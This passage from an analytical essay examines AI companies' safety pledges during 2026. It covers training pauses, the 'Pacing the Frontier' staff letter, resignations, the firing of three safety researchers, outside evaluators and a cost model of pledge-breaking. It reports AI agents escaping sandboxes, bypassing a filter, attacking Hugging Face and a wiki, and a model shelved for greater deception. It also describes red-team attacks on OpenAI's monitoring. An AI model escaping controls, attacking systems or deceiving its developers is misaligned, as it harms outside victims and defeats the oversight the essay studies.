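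By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that in its own test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when told to develop exploits, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute later got a much less reassuring result from a different test. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

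News agencies disagreed about the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to a training run on 20 September, in which an agent bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it still had a new product to sell.

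### A letter that asked nothing of the companies

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

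akrolsmir, in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 when the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement a day later in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also quotes an estimate of the share of staff who had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts. It was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

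The signatories included much of the companies' senior management. Amodei and Jain signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, while Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves.

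This makes the letter a weak example of staff pressure. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reversed a decision. The July 2026 signers were a small minority of staff, some of them executives. They asked the government to act and made no threat, so a company could endorse the letter without changing any of its training runs.

The signatories did not ask any company to stop alone because, they wrote, each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One Anthropic engineer commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that rivals were obeying them. In terms of the inequality, the signatories were trying to reduce *G*, since a company gives up less by pausing when its competitors have to pause too.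 They were not trying to raise *S*, the cost that staff can impose.

The letter asked only for the option to slow down, so people with very different views could sign it. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing while competitors advanced. Some signatories worried that antitrust law would prevent companies from cooperating, or that the tools for pacing development would concentrate power.

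Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter's vagueness was a serious fault. The letter begins with the observation that a good future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger letter.

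The letter may still have made a later slowdown more likely. Like *We Will Not Be Divided* in February, it let employees see where their counterparts at rival companies stood. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved, which would have required more of them than the letter did.

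### Four resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published his resignation letter on 9 February. He wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reports that he worried about several connected crises, not only AI, and planned to study poetry. Futurism found that the letter had little to do with the industry he was leaving. He may have had specific decisions in mind when he complained about values, but he named none, so outsiders could not hold Anthropic to account for them. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge fifteen days after he published the letter.

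Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days after Sharma in an essay for The New York Times. She objected to OpenAI introducing advertising to ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it on an unprecedented scale, and feared that it could manipulate them. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that two years earlier Altman had called advertising a "last resort". That expressed the company's preference but left room for advertising later. OpenAI had already announced the change when she resigned, so she had little chance of stopping it by leaving.

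Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both were focused on beating each other (PBS News, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also urged other employees to reconsider their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

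Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. In Hirschman's terms, he tried voice and then chose exit, and he reached far more people by leaving. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had issued much the same warning without this effect. Money may partly explain the difference. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity was due to vest and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His shares would have vested shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, so he probably gave up a great deal. He had no vested equity to lose by speaking out, unlike the employees who left OpenAI in 2024, who risked losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

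Anthropic's alignment lead shared Coxon's concern and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Coxon's complaint was about the race to build these systems and was not based on a broken promise, even though Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge seven months earlier.

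David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, so he was well placed to say whether OpenAI had broken its rules. But he blamed the company's culture, arguing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" (quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*).

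OpenAI's practice is to release a model, find problems and then strengthen the safeguards. Robinson thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grew as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which plan slowly and install several layers of protection. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted new scientific methods for ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones. After three and a half years at OpenAI, he expected the incentives for safety to come from outside the companies, which weighs against relying on staff pressure.

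OpenAI replied that it did pause training and hold back models when it needed to slow down. There were two examples from the previous two weeks, both of which it had announced before Robinson's essay appeared. OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over access to sensitive information.

None of the four resignations was over a clearly broken safety pledge. Hitzig's came closest, but it concerned advertising, and Altman's remark was not a promise. Leike's complaint in 2024 was different because OpenAI had promised his team's work a stated share of computing power. Staff can evidently resign over a company's general direction without citing a pledge, but a general complaint gives the company no particular promise to restore.

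### From Coxon's post to Amodei's essay

Coxon's resignation probably explains little of Congress's interest in AI incidents that week. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it concerned the breach, which happened while Coxon was working for a different company. His post may have made the subject harder for other members of Congress to ignore. On 3 September, five days before he resigned, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already called the incidents a "warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

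Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves, and proposed outside evaluators within companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On its own, Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI said it would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down by itself.

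Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, but Amodei had held this position for some time. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and on 31 August Anthropic had repeated its call for the whole industry to pace development, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also argued that pausing alone was futile when it withdrew its pledge in February. The essay mostly extended this position, which suggests that the resignation did not change the company's view.

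Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, he said, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI also held back work that summer without any agreement among its competitors, which gives his view some support. But these delays lasted weeks, and a company that needed a year to fix a problem would face much stronger pressure to carry on. The July letter, which Zuckerberg's own chief scientist had signed, was about that situation.

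President Trump was more strongly opposed. By 14 September he had rejected new guardrails, and later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Opponents of a slowdown have long argued that it would give China an advantage. Supporters reply that the United States and China could agree on limits they can both verify, as they might for nuclear weapons.

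The Trump administration slowed some products. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that expected officials to intervene again had a further reason to be cautious. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House before it slowed Astra in August, and that an official stressed the company had done so voluntarily.

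### Staff pressure, incidents and safety frameworks

Staff pressure is a poor explanation for the first pauses. OpenAI says it stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had described a partial halt on a podcast by 29 July, the day after the letter appeared. Coxon resigned after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and Robinson's essay came after GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved.

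Employees may have had more influence than these dates suggest. The executives who signed the letter presumably knew what their colleagues thought before it was published. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The September decisions also followed weeks of public argument in which Coxon had played a large part. Some employees who wanted caution also had authority over the models. Jain, for example, signed the letter in July and explained in September why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. She could have a say in that decision without threatening to resign, and that kind of influence is hard to represent in *S*.

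The incidents explain the timing better, as well as what the companies chose to stop. OpenAI halted runs with access to code and tools that could reach the internet, which is how its agents had escaped. Anthropic halted the kind of outside cybersecurity test in which its breaches had occurred. A company trying mainly to satisfy worried staff might have chosen something more visible, such as delaying all training.

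Not every incident led to a long pause. After OpenAI's agents crashed one of its own servers in early July, the company resumed its tests within days. The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, which reported it to the police and the public. This difference suggests that OpenAI was responding partly to exposure, but it may equally have concluded that a successful attack on another company revealed a more serious technical problem than a crashed server.

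OpenAI's safety framework can most plausibly be credited with the slowdown of Astra. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached that level, held back parts of its development, and required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. The framework gave people inside the company a threshold to cite, but it specified no safeguards for that level, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating.

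The framework is a less convincing explanation for the July halt. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack may have crossed the Critical threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm this and later wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic had removed most of its duty to pause in February but still paused some training that summer, so a pause pledge was evidently not necessary for a pause of a few weeks. A pledge might still lengthen a pause, but the two companies' incidents differed too much for a comparison of their pauses to show whether it would.

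The incidents were probably the main cause of the July pauses, and the framework probably contributed to the slowdown in August. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to explain. OpenAI attributed it to test results, and there was no report that this model had attacked anyone, so the decision could be evidence that internal testing works. But it also came days after another escape and a public pause, when OpenAI had more reason than usual to avoid a bad release.

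Internal company records could separate these explanations, especially records of when each pause began, who proposed it and what reasons they gave at the time. The case for staff pressure would be much stronger if staff had threatened to leave or refused work shortly before a decision. If decision-makers had cited a threshold and stopped work before any incident, that would support the framework as the explanation.

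The dozens of undisclosed incidents that California alleges at OpenAI could help show whether the company pauses out of concern for safety or for its reputation. If it paused after serious incidents that the public didn't know about, it was probably responding to the incidents themselves, whereas exposure mattered more if it paused only after incidents that outsiders had discovered. The state's lawsuit could make some records of these incidents public.

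## OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, and the dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders could learn what happened inside an AI company much sooner from embedded evaluators than from lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. A month later, Anthropic gave six people from the testing nonprofit METR roughly the access it had promised. OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, two of whom had worked closely with outside safety groups, and in November it announced four agreements on much narrower terms.

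### The pledges of 12 September

Anthropic's pledge came with Amodei's essay, and Altman's followed the same day. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says Anthropic pledged "employee-level access". Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). The researchers OpenAI later dismissed understood him to mean ongoing access.

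Neither phrase is exact, since few employees can see everything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the idea more precise by separating access to the model, access to information and the time an evaluator has. They observe that outside evaluators often get little of each. An employee who studies a model's safety has all three. She can run unreleased versions, read the code and the messages people write about it, ask an engineer what went wrong, and return a month later with better questions.

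OpenAI had already used outside testers, and had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments guard against blind spots. Those testers had mostly tested models and looked for gaps in their safeguards. An embedded evaluator could also check what the company said about its own conduct, for instance by reading what engineers told each other when a safeguard failed.

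OpenAI began to define its terms for outside evaluators ten days after Altman's promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Such a delay makes more sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit than for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

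### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord created no legal duties, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as self-policing.

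The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and use, and give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring worked. They would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls worked as intended. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the problems were fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces these clauses, along with the signatories' view that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

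The auditing clause is much easier to keep than Altman's promise. It doesn't give the auditor a desk, a minimum period or the right to question staff, and the reports go to the board, not the public. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the signatories also have no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could probably satisfy the clause by hiring a firm for a few weeks to test its monitoring software.

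The accord covers more companies than the September pledges. It is also useful for auditors to check whether a company's controls operate as intended, because that comes close to checking whether the company keeps its word. But OpenAI had now made both a demanding promise and an easy one about outside scrutiny, and it could keep the easy one and cite that.

### Three dismissals

In the same week, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, who had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, worked on tests of whether models share their developers' aims. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July staff letter made popular.

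The three had co-authored a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A person or another program can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning internally, which could make them more capable but harder to monitor. The three said they had raised concerns about such designs inside OpenAI.

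*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

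According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of being the source. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had contracted him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. He denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him. Korbak had talked to him on Signal and in OpenAI's Slack workspace. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

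The three researchers report somewhat different explanations from OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that on his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Both posts appear in another NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang said OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it within minutes.

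OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking about safety. It said in its first statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and told NPR that these went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

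### What nobody has proved

Much of the dispute concerns disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited these messages as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this work, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. Deleted messages can't be used to establish whether someone leaked a secret, so the researchers also lost evidence that might have cleared them.

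The explanation for Wang's dismissal is especially hard to follow. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI did not object to the inbox access itself. The company may have objected to something Wang did with what she read. Wang says she shared none of it, and the three researchers mention a rumour about a board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

OpenAI could have a legitimate grievance. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the inquiry concerned architecture. Even Anthropic kept model architecture off limits when it opened its systems to METR. Many companies would dismiss an employee who passed such details to an outsider without permission. But all three researchers deny doing so, and OpenAI has published nothing that would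 let anyone check.

The researchers' own explanation is no better established. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritising safety over the near-term interests" of the company. Their advocacy was inconvenient, and the dismissals came while OpenAI was negotiating with the kind of outside groups they wanted to let in. But by the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, so support for caution was not enough to get someone dismissed. The three had also argued over outside access and the design of future models, where OpenAI had much more to lose.

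### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers published their case on 8 October in an open letter to three safety bodies at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the exit terms that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, they might have lost their vested equity for publishing it.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni made three requests of OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. First, they asked it to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing the auditors' access. Second, they asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models and, as long as safety depends on that ability, to stop pursuing developments that weaken it. Third, they asked it to publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear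 rules for working with outside groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered the next morning. The three had written to oversight bodies, but OpenAI's research leaders sent the reply. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces it in full. The leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to keep models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks.

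They offered only general assurances about the rules for talking to outsiders, saying that they encouraged debate, forgave good-faith mistakes and already had many researchers working productively with independent groups. They did not say which app an employee should use, what needed approval or whom to ask.

The dismissals led to little official action. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send it a demand for transparency, but a single member cannot compel an answer. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI withheld judgement on the dismissals, but did not think any law he knew of would protect disclosures to a private safety organisation. California's subpoena to OpenAI and the state's November lawsuit arose from the agents' attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta also criticised an internal culture that put growth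 ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the state might ask about the dismissals too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic then became more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that any redactions or limits on access be disclosed.

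Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which officials keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

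METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who would receive more information and could publish without approval.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which examine AI models for safety problems. The table compares the terms.

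| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Access to staff and internal messages | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No end date reported | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues; access to messages unclear | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
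| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Pre-approved staff; no Slack | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a broader test of its monitoring still under negotiation | Unclear | Interviews unclear; no Slack | Unclear |
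| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Pre-approved staff; no Slack | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training runs | Unclear | Interviews unclear; no Slack | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

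The main sources for the OpenAI entries are thezvi and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. Von Arx told NPR that nobody had access to Slack and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees.

These are useful projects. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and whether the models have tried to do so during internal use. It can list the questions it could not answer and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so it may well find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, as it has before. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, although OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

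Goodfire's project is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its researchers will use its tools to examine what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's staff will use the results to improve training. thezvi compares the project to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn. The training may become safer, but outsiders will not learn much about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

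### A first stage or a narrow reading?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as pilots. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Some evidence supports that expectation. Transluce's second assessment should cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, and METR's second project would be broader than its first. Starting with a trial is also sensible when assessors will handle some of a company's most valuable secrets. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to the most important sensitive tools and models.

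The dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers argued that the November structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

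By the standard of Charnock and colleagues, the agreements give the assessors a fair amount of access to models, less information than an employee has, and much less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is very close to what Altman had promised.

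Anthropic's agreement makes OpenAI's caution harder to defend. Anthropic has similar secrets and competes for the same customers, yet a month earlier it had brought six METR staff into its offices and given them access like that of its own risk teams. OpenAI had some reason to be more careful after a suspected leak, but it could have excluded model architecture, as Anthropic did, and still let assessors read Slack messages about safety incidents.

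OpenAI also changed which promise it measured itself against. It wrote that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, but according to thezvi it did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord's loose clause on outside evaluators, but they do not provide employee-like access.

OpenAI's description of a first stage would be more convincing if the follow-on work it has outlined led to what Altman promised. Transluce would return for about eight weeks, and METR would test a monitoring system, but neither plan includes evaluators who stay, read internal messages and talk to whomever they like. On the evidence available in November, the researchers are right that OpenAI has substituted something weaker for what it pledged. It could still prove them wrong by setting a date for full access, or by giving one assessor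 the terms METR has at Anthropic.

Pressure may still have had some effect. The dismissals drew attention to the September pledge, and OpenAI then publicly promised to announce its assessors within weeks. It announced them a little over five weeks later. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, which it did not do. They had also feared that it would give auditors much more limited access, which was closer to what happened.

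### Evaluators, frightened staff and the chance of exposure

Evaluators can raise *p*, the chance that a breach comes to light, for staff, customers and officials at once. One example is METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood had six days on site and had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Their findings still shocked Coxon into resigning from Anthropic days later, even though the report was about a different company.

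OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests how much can stay hidden without such reports. The company reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it.

The invented firm used earlier can show how evaluators and staff interact. Exposure would cost it $120bn, and keeping the pledge would cost it $20bn. Suppose that employees would reveal a breach with a probability of 0.5, and that an embedded evaluator would independently find and publish it with a probability of 0.4. The chance that at least one of them does so is

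*p* = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

The firm's expected loss from breaking the pledge rises from $60bn to $84bn. If several dismissals frighten the staff and the chance that they speak out falls to 0.1, the expected loss without an evaluator is only $12bn, and the firm breaks its pledge. With an evaluator, *p* is 0.46 and the expected loss is about $55bn, so the firm still keeps its pledge.

But evaluators depend on staff, because an outsider facing millions of messages and log entries needs someone to tell her where to look. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If frightened employees tell the evaluator so little that her chance of finding the breach falls to 0.05, *p* drops to 0.145. The expected loss is then $17.4bn, less than the cost of the delay, so the firm breaks its pledge even with an evaluator present.

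Apollo's terms could have some of this effect. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its assessors, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something. These rules may reduce misunderstandings and protect secrets, but they also mean that OpenAI may have to be told about an employee's contact with Apollo before the employee can report a broken promise.

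Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next "without being told why". Both had reason to stress the damage, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's employees. But their account is plausible because OpenAI did not explain what employees were allowed to do. If it had named a leaked document, other employees could have concluded that they were safe if they leaked nothing. Because OpenAI made only a general charge of mishandling information, a cautious employee might avoid conversations that it would have allowed.

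The dismissals also removed people who could have argued for better terms. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access to the Hugging Face records, and Balesni had questioned the bargaining over later assessments. Both were gone when OpenAI signed its agreements in November. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI had forced the exit of employees who were using voice. They could still criticise the result in public, but without being able to see what the assessors were missing.

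## Would the costs outweigh the stakes when AI automates AI research?

Between 2023 and late 2026, AI companies still needed people for most of their research, and breaking a safety pledge usually let a company release a product only a few weeks or months sooner. When AI is close to automating AI research, a few months might decide which company leads the industry. Keeping a pledge could then harm a company far more than any penalty that staff, customers and officials could impose for breaking it.

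### The same firm with more at stake

In ordinary times the invented firm kept its pledge, because the delay cost $20bn and breaking the pledge carried an expected loss of $60bn. Suppose the firm is now close to the threshold, and its pledge requires a six-month pause that would cost it $200bn, a fifth of its value. Exposure would still cost it $120bn, and the chance of exposure is still one half, so the expected loss from breaking the pledge is still $60bn. Because that is less than the cost of the pause, the firm breaks the pledge.

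Better detection would not give the firm a financial reason to pause. Even if exposure were certain, the firm would lose $120bn but gain $200bn by continuing. With a 50% chance of exposure, the combined losses from staff, customers and officials would have to reach $400bn, or 40% of the firm's value, before pausing made financial sense.

Staff are the most likely source of such a loss. Suppose so many of them would stop work together that *S* rises from $50bn to $400bn. The total is then $470bn, the expected loss is $235bn, and the pledge holds. If AI systems then do half of these employees' work, so that a stoppage does half as much damage, *S* drops to $200bn, the expected loss to $135bn, and the pledge fails again.

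| Situation (amounts in $bn, chance of exposure one half) | *S* | *C* | *R* | Expected loss from breaking | Cost of keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delay | 50 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 20 | Keeps |
| Six-month pause near the threshold | 50 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 200 | Breaks |
| Staff can stop work together | 400 | 20 | 50 | 235 | 200 | Keeps |
| AI does half of those employees' work | 200 | 20 | 50 | 135 | 200 | Breaks |

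The failure in the second row depends on the $200bn figure, since the firm would still accept any pause that cost less than $60bn. The third row assumes that staff would act together and that the firm's leaders believe they would. The fourth assumes that the damage from a stoppage shrinks in proportion to the work that AI takes over, which may be wrong. If it is right, the pledge fails early, once AI has taken over little more than a sixth of staff's work and *S* falls below $330bn.

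### What a six-month lead is worth

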